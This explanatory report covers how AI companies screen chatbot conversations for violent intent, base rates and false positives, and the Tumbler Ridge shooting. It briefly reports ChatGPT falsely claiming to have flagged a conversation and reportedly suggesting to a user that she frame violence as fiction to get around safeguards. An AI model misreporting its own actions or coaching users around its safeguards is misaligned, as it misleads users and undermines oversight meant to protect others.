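# Base rates and false positives in flagging dangerous intent in AI conversation logs

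## How chatbot conversations are screened and how errors are counted

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), scan what people type into them. They mostly use software because there is far more text than staff could read. When the software flags a conversation as violent, an employee may read it, close the account and, in a few cases, tell the police. OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

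Very few chatbot users are preparing an attack. Many more write thrillers, rage about a former partner, read about past massacres or make jokes in poor taste, and some of what they type resembles what an attacker would type. Any screen will therefore flag some harmless people and miss some dangerous ones. Critics argue that most of the people flagged will be harmless, or that monitoring does harm however accurate it is. Defenders point to attackers who told a chatbot what they were going to do. Much of the dispute depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

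Attack planning means preparing serious violence against other people, and excludes fiction, fantasy, anger, research and self-harm. A flag is an automated mark that sends a conversation or an account to further review. A referral is a report about a user that a company makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a post from April 28, 2026, describes a pipeline in which software first screens what users write and how they behave. The software uses classifiers (models trained to sort material into categories such as "threat" and "harmless"), reasoning models (language models that work through a case in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files. The classifiers process text, images and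 audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

Such software finds only what its builders set it to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators once focused on fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material and did not yet search for signs of distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were.

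Trained staff then read what the software has flagged. They look at the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior because, as OpenAI concedes, software can pick up a worrying signal and miss the intent behind it. A reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or pass it up for a closer look. For a serious breach, OpenAI bans the user's account and tries to close their other accounts and block new ones. Users can appeal. How carefully staff can read each case depends on staffing, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

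A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, where staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioral experts on hard cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." The user need not have specified a target, a means and a time. Eight months earlier, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote of "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" and said it was not referring self-harm cases. The newer wording looks looser, but wording alone can't show whether reviewers now refer cases they would not have referred before.

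A case ends in dismissal, a ban or a referral, and a referral can come with a ban. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a lighter penalty. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The software ends the chat before any employee has read it, so its mistakes affect the user directly.

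Some human reading of chats happens outside this pipeline. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found from leaked documents that people also read ChatGPT prompts to improve the models. A chatbot's claim to have flagged a conversation is not evidence that a flag exists. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT repeatedly told a user named Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats and found that the claim was false.

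### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) introduced its Safeguards team of policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence staff. Under an emergency exception in its support pages on government requests, Anthropic may disclose user information if it believes that someone faces imminent physical harm or death. Most of what outsiders know about how a conversation comes to be disclosed is from individual cases. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) pieces together two of these cases from news reports.

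On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. Some weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the following night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had not confirmed this when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared. OpenAI follows the same steps in the same order. Brinsa, who does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet, complains that its policies set out what it may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold.

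Less information is available about how Google screens conversations. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover what the chatbot should not produce. Google's privacy page (2026) presents human review as a way to improve Gemini, and an older TechRadar article, *From chatterbox to archive*, reported that Google detaches conversations from accounts before reviewers see them. Reviewers who cannot see whose chat they are reading cannot report the user, so this process does not screen for attackers, though Google may well run a separate one that does.

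OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives exact counts for January to June 2026 of reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation material (126,597), government requests for the content of chats (146) and emergency requests (28). For violence, the company has reported only "over 200" referrals in a quarter. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not break this figure down by country, type of threat or outcome, compare it with an earlier quarter, or give the number of users behind it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI also left out how many accounts it had banned and what it means by "warning signs." The company has promised a first safety report for early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include.

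Anthropic also counts what it reports to the clearinghouse, which came to 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025. Its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover content moderation, enforcement actions and complaints for some features of Claude. Complaints are a poor guide to mistakes, though, because wrongly banned users may move to another chatbot without complaining, and rightly banned users may complain anyway.

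### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A screen either flags a user or doesn't, and each user either is or isn't planning an attack. This gives four possible outcomes, shown here for 10,000 imaginary users, of whom 100 are planners. The example uses a share of planners far higher than is realistic only to keep the numbers readable.

| | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack | Total |
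|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population that is planning an attack (100 out of 10,000, or 1%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of planners that the system flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless users that it flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged users who are planners (80 out of 179, or about 45%).

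The false positive rate and precision cause the most confusion. The false positive rate is the share of harmless users who are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged users who are planners. In the table, the false positive rate is 1%, but 55% of the flags are wrong. Precision is what matters to a police officer deciding how seriously to take a report. It depends on the base rate and drops steeply when planners are rare.

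Accuracy, the share of users classified correctly, is of little use here. The system in the table classifies 9,881 of the 10,000 users correctly, or 98.8%, while a system that never flagged anyone would get 99% right.

The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, measures how much a flag should raise the odds that a user is a planner. In this example it is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. Before the flag, the odds that a given user was a planner were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 80 gives odds of 80 to 99, or 45%, as before. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how common planners are in the population, so it allows a fairer comparison between two systems than precision does. The comparison still assumes that planners write in much the same ways in both populations, and that harmless users do too.

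Each stage of a pipeline has its own version of this table. Suppose reviewers read the 179 flagged cases and escalate 60 of the 80 planners and 9 of the 99 harmless users. Precision rises from 45% to 87%. Sensitivity across both stages falls from 80% to 60%, because the reviewers drop some planners the software caught and never see the ones it missed. Reviewers also have a harder job than the software, because the only harmless users they see are those whose chats the software flagged as dangerous.

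An error rate means little unless the reader knows which stage of screening it measures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) concerned the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge killings, whose account OpenAI had flagged and banned without referring her to the police. If she was already planning an attack at the time, the software's flag was a true positive, but the decision not to refer her was a false negative.

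A company can fill in only part of the table from its own logs. It knows the row totals, which are the numbers of users it flagged and did not flag. Reviewing the flagged users gives it an estimate of how many are planners. It has no such estimate for the 9,821 others unless it pays people to read a random sample of unflagged accounts, and with realistic base rates even a large sample would probably contain no planners. A company could therefore estimate and publish precision, at least roughly, but sensitivity is much harder to estimate.

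### Messages, conversations or accounts

The table counts users, but it could equally have counted messages or conversations, which would have given the same software quite different error rates.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and each user sends 1,000 messages a year. The false positive rate is 0.001% per message, but the share of accounts wrongly flagged at least once in a year can reach 1%. In practice that share would be somewhat lower because false flags cluster, so a horror writer might get ten while most people get none. Both rates are accurate, but a company that wanted to look good would quote the per-message rate.

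Sensitivity rises as the unit being screened grows from a single message to a whole account. If someone planning violence writes 50 incriminating messages, the classifier has to flag only one of them for the account to count as caught. OpenAI also argues that a message may seem harmless alone, while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes an October 2025 report, mainly about scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, in which the company said it looks for patterns of behavior "rather than isolated model interactions." In the Florida messages, a threat followed within a day by talk of a new gun is more alarming than either remark alone.

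But longer records also contain more that can be misread. Someone who spends six months researching a novel about a school shooting also produces a pattern, probably a more consistent one than most attackers do.

The number of planners also depends on the period used for counting. A man who plans an attack for two weeks and then gives up is a planner in a yearly count, but on only 14 of 365 days in a daily one. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people, since one person can have several accounts. OpenAI has not explained whether its 200-odd referrals are people, accounts or separate reports.

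### What makes a flag correct

The column headed "planning an attack" doesn't specify what makes a flag a true positive, which is the hardest question. The loosest standard, violent talk, requires only that the user wrote a threat or described a plan. A stricter standard, real intent, requires that the user meant it and was preparing to act. The strictest standard requires that an attack would have happened if nobody had intervened.

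The choice of standard can change precision greatly even when the software stays the same. Of the 179 flagged users, perhaps 170 wrote something that any reader would call a threat, 80 meant it, and 15 would have carried it out. Precision is then 95%, 45% or 8%, depending on the standard. The definition of attack planning given earlier matches the middle standard, but a reviewer who has only the text can be sure only about the loosest one.

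*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, describes a case whose classification depends on the standard used. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He noted where she spent her time and described waiting for her in a parking lot. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, the police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had owned no guns. The case is clearly a true positive if the standard is violent talk. The detail of the plan is fair evidence of intent, but whether he would have killed her is unknown.

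Other cases are less clear. The San Francisco user told a reporter that he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. According to Brinsa, the woman in Florida told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Someone who doubts these explanations still has no way to prove them false.

If a company reports a man, officers visit him, and nobody gets hurt, the outcome doesn't reveal whether the visit stopped an attack or he never intended one. Finding out how often each happens would require leaving a set of equally alarming users alone and counting how many went on to kill, an experiment no company could defend. OpenAI says that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots," and Rijo looked at the two news stories it linked in support. Neither story can show that there was an attack to disrupt. One is about a cyberstalking case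 in Florida. In the other, the Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over chats about killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over the man's own messages without ChatGPT's replies.

What investigators find afterwards can help show whether the person intended harm. A loaded weapon, a map of the building or a message to a friend makes real intent much more likely. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, since the police may have arrived before the person made any preparations. A conviction is also weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because in many places making a threat is a crime whether or not the person meant to carry it out.

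Attackers whom the software missed are easier to identify if they act, because the police can then search their chat histories. Missed planners who later back out are never counted, and in the records they look the same as the 9,801 harmless users whom the software correctly did not flag.

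## The statistical objection to searching for rare events

Critics who make the statistical objection argue that screening everyone for attackers would fail even if a company could settle what makes a flag correct and measure its software's errors exactly. People planning attacks are so rare, in their view, that even excellent software would produce far more false flags than correct ones, and investigators would spend their time on harmless people. Doctors face the same problem with tests for rare diseases. It became a political argument after September 11, 2001, when the US government considered searching ordinary people's records for signs of terrorism.

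### Bayes' rule and a billion users

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged user is a planner. It needs the base rate (b), the sensitivity (s) and the false positive rate (f). Among N users there are bN planners, and the software flags sbN of them. There are also (1 − b)N harmless users, and the software flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the flagged planners by everyone flagged cancels N and leaves:

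precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The same rule in the odds form used earlier is:

odds after a flag = b/(1 − b) × s/f

Here b/(1 − b) is the odds before any flag, and s/f is the likelihood ratio.

If a chatbot has a billion users in a year and 1,000 of them are planning an attack, software that flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 planners and about a million harmless users. Precision is then about 0.09%, or one real case in every 1,112 flags. These numbers are illustrative, and the 1,000 in particular is an assumption rather than an estimate. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a user is a planner start at 1 to 999,999, and a flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of 900, which brings them to about 1 to 1,111.

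Catching all 1,000 planners would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%. For half of the flags to be correct, the software could flag only 900 harmless users alongside the 900 planners it already catches, which would require a false positive rate of about one in 1.1 million. A rate that low would also be hard to prove. To be 95% confident of it, the company would have to run the software on about 3.3 million users known to be harmless and get no false flags.

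*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), by the mathematician Marco Pollanen, rearranges the formula to calculate how strong a flag must be to reach a given precision. For half of all flags to be right, the likelihood ratio has to be at least 99 when the base rate is 1%, and about 32 when it is 3%. The paper is about the tools that US courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence if released before trial, which have ratios of about 2 to 6. One of them, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 in data from a Florida county. In that data, 17.3% of people were later arrested for a violent offense, so the tool's high-risk label was right 47% of the time. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would make the label right only 12% of the time. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it doesn't change how people are ranked by risk.

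The hypothetical chatbot screen, with a ratio of 900, is already remarkably good by that standard, but it would need a ratio of a million. The comparison is a little unfair to chat screening, because court tools work mostly from criminal records, and a written statement of whom someone plans to kill and when is much stronger evidence than an old arrest.

People who work on scanning policy also apply error rates to the wrong group. Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill* describes a dispute over scanning private messages for adults grooming children. The European Commission had assumed a false alarm rate of 10% and one million grooming messages, and arrived at 100,000 false alarms. The researchers Anderson and Gilbert replied that Europeans send 10 billion texts a day, so a 10% rate would produce a billion false alarms daily, or 625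 for every police officer in Europe. The Commission's figure is about right if 10% is the share of alarms that are wrong, while Anderson and Gilbert's is right if 10% is the share of harmless messages that set off an alarm. Readers can't use a proposal's error rate unless they know which of these it measures.

### How small errors add up

Errors on single messages add up over a year, as described earlier, so even a classifier that raises one false alarm per million messages would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users who send 1,000 messages each. A thousand messages a year is a reasonable guess. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users sending 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, or about 1,300 messages a year for each weekly user. To reach 50% precision for whole accounts,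 the classifier could raise only about one false alarm in every 1.1 billion messages.

This calculation assumes that each message carries a separate chance of error, and a 2003 dispute shows how much that assumption can matter. The US Defense Department was then researching Total Information Awareness, a program to search huge collections of personal data for terrorists. USACM, the policy committee of the main American society of computer scientists, objected in its *Letter from ACM Senate Committee on Armed Services Leaders* (2003). It wrote that a system that misclassified only 0.1% of records could wrongly identify up to 3 million citizens a year if it ran monthly on everybody. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) pointed out in a footnote in *Information Awareness* that this assumes the system flags mostly new people each month. If it flags the same people every time, the yearly figure could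 be up to ten times too high.

False flags from chat classifiers would probably cluster on the same people too. Suppose the million false flags in the example fall on only 100,000 users, ten each. Precision per user would then be about 0.9% instead of 0.09%, which is still very low, and 100,000 people would still be wrongly flagged.

Errors also add up when software combines many weak signs. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10^35, so a match would seem conclusive. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, the chance rises to about 0.02%, because an innocent person matches five on average. In a city of a million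 innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

The result depends heavily on the cutoff. On the same assumptions, requiring 20 matches would reduce false flags to about one per three million people. It would also miss more real attackers, and Pollanen's model doesn't cover how many. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because matches tend to occur together. Someone researching a thriller might ask about rifles, police response times and the layout of a courthouse, and a simple count would treat these as three separate coincidences even though they share one innocent reason.

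People who leave more data behind get more false flags. Pollanen's 2026 paper uses illustrative figures to compare two groups with the same rate of violence, one of which the police watch more closely. Harmless people have each risk marker 15% of the time in the less watched group and 35% in the more watched one. With ten markers and a base rate of 3%, the same rule has a precision of 64% in the less watched group and 11% in the more watched one. Something similar could happen to people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, because they give the software more text to misclassify.

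### Schneier's trillion events

The security writer Bruce Schneier made the best-known version of the argument in his 2006 Wired article *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*. He imagined a system that sifts a trillion events a year, or about ten emails, calls, purchases or website visits per American per day. Ten of the trillion are real terrorist plots. The system misses one plot in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events.

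The system would then raise 10 billion false alarms a year, or a billion for every real plot. The police would have to look into 27 million potential plots a day. Schneier then cut the false positive rate to one in a million, which he called absurdly accurate, and still got 2,750 false alarms a day. He added that lowering the rate this far would make the software miss some of the ten real plots.

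The trillion events happen to match the messages in the chatbot example, where a billion users send 1,000 each. But Schneier counted events rather than people, and he counted each plot as one event, although real plotters make many calls and purchases. If each of the ten plots left 1,000 traces and the system caught them all, still only one alarm in a million would be real at the 1% false positive rate. At the stricter rate, the share of real alarms would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 100, but the police would still face 2,750 false alarms a day.

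Schneier's argument also depends on how similar the cases are and what a false alarm leads to. He thought data mining worked very well against credit card fraud, where about 1% of cards were stolen and misused each year, thieves bought similar things, and a false alarm led only to a phone call to the cardholder. At that base rate, about 48% of the flags from a test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would be correct. He expected data mining to fail against terrorism because plots are rare and unlike each other, and a false alarm sends investigators after an innocent person. How well his argument applies to chatbots therefore depends partly on what follows a false flag. If an employee spends ten minutes reading, that is closer to the phone call than to the investigation.

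### Jonas and Harper on missing patterns

In December 2006 an IBM engineer and a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute published a longer critique, *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006). They support investigations that start from a known suspect and follow the links to other people. They point out that the US authorities already knew of two of the September 11 hijackers and could have traced others from them. They oppose what they call predictive data mining, in which a computer searches everyone's records for a pattern that predicts terrorism.

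Part of their argument uses the same arithmetic. They describe a test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly reports it in 1% of healthy people. If 300 million people are screened and 0.1% of them are ill, the test finds 297,000 patients, but nearly three million healthy people are also sent for a biopsy. They also note that companies using data mining to choose whom to send advertising are wrong more than 90% of the time, which is tolerable because a wasted letter costs about a dollar.

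Jonas and Harper also make an argument that doesn't depend on the base-rate arithmetic. Developers can train a fraud model on thousands of known frauds a year. Terrorists mount one or two major attacks every few years, each planned differently, so they conclude that software has no reliable pattern to learn. They think looking for unusual behavior instead would be no better, because nearly everyone is unusual in some way and a terrorist can take care to act normally.

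This objection applies only partly to chatbots. It was aimed at programs that would have looked at indirect traces such as travel and purchases, where it is unclear what a plot looks like. A chatbot user may state the plan outright. Software can recognize a sentence about shooting up a sheriff's office as a threat without a record of past massacres, because ordinary language supplies plenty of examples of threats. But there are few examples showing how people who act on such sentences differ from people who only write them. The objection is therefore weak against software that looks for violent talk, but much stronger against software that is supposed to detect real intent. There it applies to testing as well as training, because with a few dozen known attackers, a company can't measure sensitivity with any precision, however good its model is.

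### Which assumption matters most

The example's conclusion could change with different inputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-driven scams and impersonation, recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates because people seldom know the true one. The table below shows precision across such a range for a billion users, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

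| Planners per billion users | False positive rate 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| False flags a year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A tenfold rise in the base rate improves precision about as much as a tenfold fall in the false positive rate. Sensitivity matters far less, because halving it to 45% would at most halve the figures in the table, while the other two inputs could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

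The false positive rate is still the more important of the two in practice. It alone determines how many harmless people the software flags, as the bottom row shows, and a company can lower it by improving the software or raising the cutoff. A company can't control how many planners there are, but it can change the base rate by screening a narrower group. Suppose it could pick out 10 million users who include 500 of the 1,000 planners. With the original software, precision within that group would be about 4%, almost 50 times higher than before, with about 10,000 false flags instead of a million. However, the software would never look at the other 500 planners. Jonas and Harper say that false positives will make the results useless unless investigators can first narrow the search to data with a high incidence of real terrorist information.

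The false positive rate also depends on who the harmless users are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.88, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 88% of the time. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, but the share of alerts that are false does. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for each real one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real, and that base rate is still a thousand times higher than the one in the chatbot example.

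At the 2% rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to look like attacks. A company that tested its chat classifier on recipes and homework would therefore overestimate its precision. A better test would use harmless chats that resemble dangerous ones, such as those from crime writers, people with violent intrusive thoughts and furious ex-husbands.

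Opponents of the objection complain, with some justice, that its error rates are invented. The arithmetic shows what follows from a false positive rate of 0.1%, but not that any company's software has that rate. When academics predicted that message scanning would produce millions of errors a day, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked what the estimate was based on. It also recalled that critics had made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, software for scanning images, and that the predicted errors did not occur. PhotoDNA is a poor precedent for chats, because it checks whether a picture matches a known illegal one, a question with a definite answer, whereas a chat classifier has to guess what somebody means to do.

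### Weak proof and useful leads

The objection is often stated more strongly than the numbers justify. Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* quotes a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Rudmin assumed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans and a system that identifies 40% of them with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Its precision would be 1.3%. With much better software that identifies 90% of terrorists and has a false positive rate of 0.001%, precision would be 23%. Rudmin called the system useless in both cases and noted that 23% was well below the odds of a coin flip.

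Rudmin's weaker system is far more precise than a coin flip. Flipping a coin for every American would pick out 150 million people, including 500 of the terrorists, a precision of one in 300,000. Rudmin's system picks out about 30,400 people, including 400 terrorists. A reader called Tom made this comparison in the comments under Schneier's *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2012), a post about a US program to detect criminal intent in airline passengers. Tom calculated that the system was about 4,000 times better than a coin, and argued that it should be compared with what airports already did. Tom agreed that it would be a terrible way to decide guilt, but thought it could help choose whom to search. Another reader objected that being singled out does people lasting harm. A third thought the false positives wouldn't matter much as long as a flag gave the government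 no new power over anyone.

In the chatbot example, a flag raises the probability that a user is a planner from one in a million to one in 1,112. That is far too low to justify an arrest, but it makes flagging an excellent way to choose which accounts to read. A million accounts picked at random would contain one planner on average, while the million flagged accounts would contain 900. At ten minutes per account, reading the flagged accounts would take about 100 full-time employees. A large AI company could afford them, but the small OpenAI team described earlier could not do the work, and no police force could handle a million reports a year.

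An example from Jonas and Harper also shows that a list can be a useful lead without being proof. Shortly after September 11, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, searched his files for people he thought might have ties to terrorism, using ethnicity, religion and other criteria. The search produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the list was wrong. But if Asher had produced it in August 2001, it would have been an extraordinary lead, however objectionable the method, because it included five of the 19 hijackers. Their better criticism is that he designed the search after the attack, when everybody knew who the attackers were and how they had operated, so its results don't show that the same search would have worked beforehand.

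Jensen and colleagues answered the objection on technical grounds in 2003. They said critics assumed the software would judge each person separately, only once, and with only a yes or no. Real software can rank people by risk, so investigators can start at the top, and it can collect more information on the highest-ranked people before judging them again. In their simulation, a second pass averaged each person's score with the scores of their contacts. Members of a terrorist cell raised each other's scores and innocent people lowered each other's, which made the software more accurate at every cutoff.

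They acknowledged that their simulated population was 2% terrorists, while even extremely high estimates for the United States were less than one in 10,000. They also acknowledged that averaging over contacts would give almost no advantage against an attacker acting alone. That is a serious problem for chatbots, because the user is the only person in the conversation. Ranking users and looking more than once would still work, and the companies' pipelines do both in some form.

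Medicine handles weak tests similarly. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) explains that medicine often accepts more false positives in tests for infectious diseases to avoid missing contagious people, and a professional then examines each case. Pollanen says the 2026 result applies only to decisions, such as detention, that need high confidence about an individual, and doesn't rule out predictions that deprive nobody of liberty.

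Human review of flagged users helps only if reviewers can distinguish people planning attacks from everyone else. To raise the probability that a flagged user is planning an attack from one in 1,112 to one in two, the review would need its own likelihood ratio of about 1,100, and the harmless users it must rule out are the ones who most resemble attackers. A doctor can get new information by ordering a biopsy, but a reviewer often has only more of the same person's writing and may be misled by whatever misled the software. The police can find out whether someone owns a gun, but only after the company has reported that person.

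Far fewer conversations are reported to police than the million falsely flagged in the example. OpenAI's 200-odd referrals in a quarter would come to roughly 800 in a year. Assuming a billion users, that would be fewer than one false referral per million users even if every referral concerned a harmless person. Neither the false-flag arithmetic nor the small number of referrals shows how many referrals are right, since 800 could include 400 planners or four.

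The objection is strongest when a flag has consequences before anyone checks it, as with ChatGPT's new ability to end a chat on its own. If its software were as accurate as the hypothetical detector, more than 99.9% of the people it cut off would be harmless. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much losing a chat harms them.

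## The case for screening chats and reporting threats

Supporters of screening can accept this arithmetic and still want companies to screen. They argue that no company sends raw flags to the police, and that human reviewers can clear harmless users whom the software could not. They also think that a company that has read a threat has some obligation to the people threatened. Their main example is Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people eight months after OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account.

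### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's software flagged the account. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees then debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the company's test for a report, which requires a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

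OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarizes a magazine article, based on undisclosed sources, about what she wrote. According to the article, OpenAI closed her first account over mass-killing scenarios set in a famous real mall, and on the second she presented violent situations as fictional or hypothetical after ChatGPT had suggested this as a way around its safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article.

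On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI fought in court to keep her chats sealed, but a California judge ordered their release on December 3, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The documents are due out on December 8, without the passages on weapons and explosives. Until then, outsiders know about the chats only from leaks and court filings.

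Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that, based on what OpenAI could see in June 2025, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning." She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found it today. OpenAI's public policy wording doesn't make clear whether its threshold changed. O'Leary's statement is better evidence that it did, because it describes a case that the old criteria excluded and the new ones include.

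O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago," which was before the killings. She did not say in the letter whether anyone rechecked accounts the company had already banned. If nobody did, Van Rootselaar's case may have started to qualify for a referral while she was still alive, without anyone noticing.

Who made the original decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 lawsuits filed in September by people who were present at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public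 relations played any part. If the plaintiffs are right, human reviewers identified the threat and the company ignored them, whereas Kwon's account would put more of the fault on the standard the company applied. In both versions, the software flagged the first account and missed the second.

The old test may even have been applied correctly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so in June 2025 it was probably not imminent. That is a reason to doubt the test, because someone can prepare for most of a year, and a test of imminence will catch such a person only if the company is still watching shortly before the attack. OpenAI made that less likely by banning the account.

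### Who wanted a lower threshold

Employees who had read Van Rootselaar's messages were the first to argue for reporting her. Since the attack, specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a worrying person is moving toward violence, have argued more generally for reporting threats made in chats. Mother Jones (2026) interviewed five leaders in the field. Attackers often reveal their intent beforehand, which the profession calls leakage, and long chatbot conversations give them a new place to do it. A classmate can notice and report an alarming social media post, but almost nobody outside the company can see a ChatGPT conversation, so if the company doesn't report a threat, there may be no one else who can.

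These specialists also think that companies wait for too much certainty. Before many mass shootings, a relative, a teacher or a coworker noticed something worrying but knew too little to judge it. A company that has only the chats is in the same position. A threat assessment team can gather the missing information, so these specialists see a referral as a request for someone better informed to look into the concern. One specialist in US law enforcement told Mother Jones that organizations record a concern, discuss it, and then talk themselves out of reporting it because they dwell on the consequences of a wrongful report.

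The specialists had little faith in bans. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar to limit its own risk, leaving her free to use another chatbot. Another practitioner had often seen people get around a ban and continue as before. A ban may also teach someone which words to avoid, and if the reports about the second account are accurate, Van Rootselaar did become more careful.

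Politicians and former insiders have gone further and asked for outside control of the threshold. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it looked from the outside as if OpenAI could have prevented the deaths. Solomon said the company's promises "do not go far enough," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which points out that OpenAI can reverse its voluntary changes at any time. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticized letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people currently looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them.

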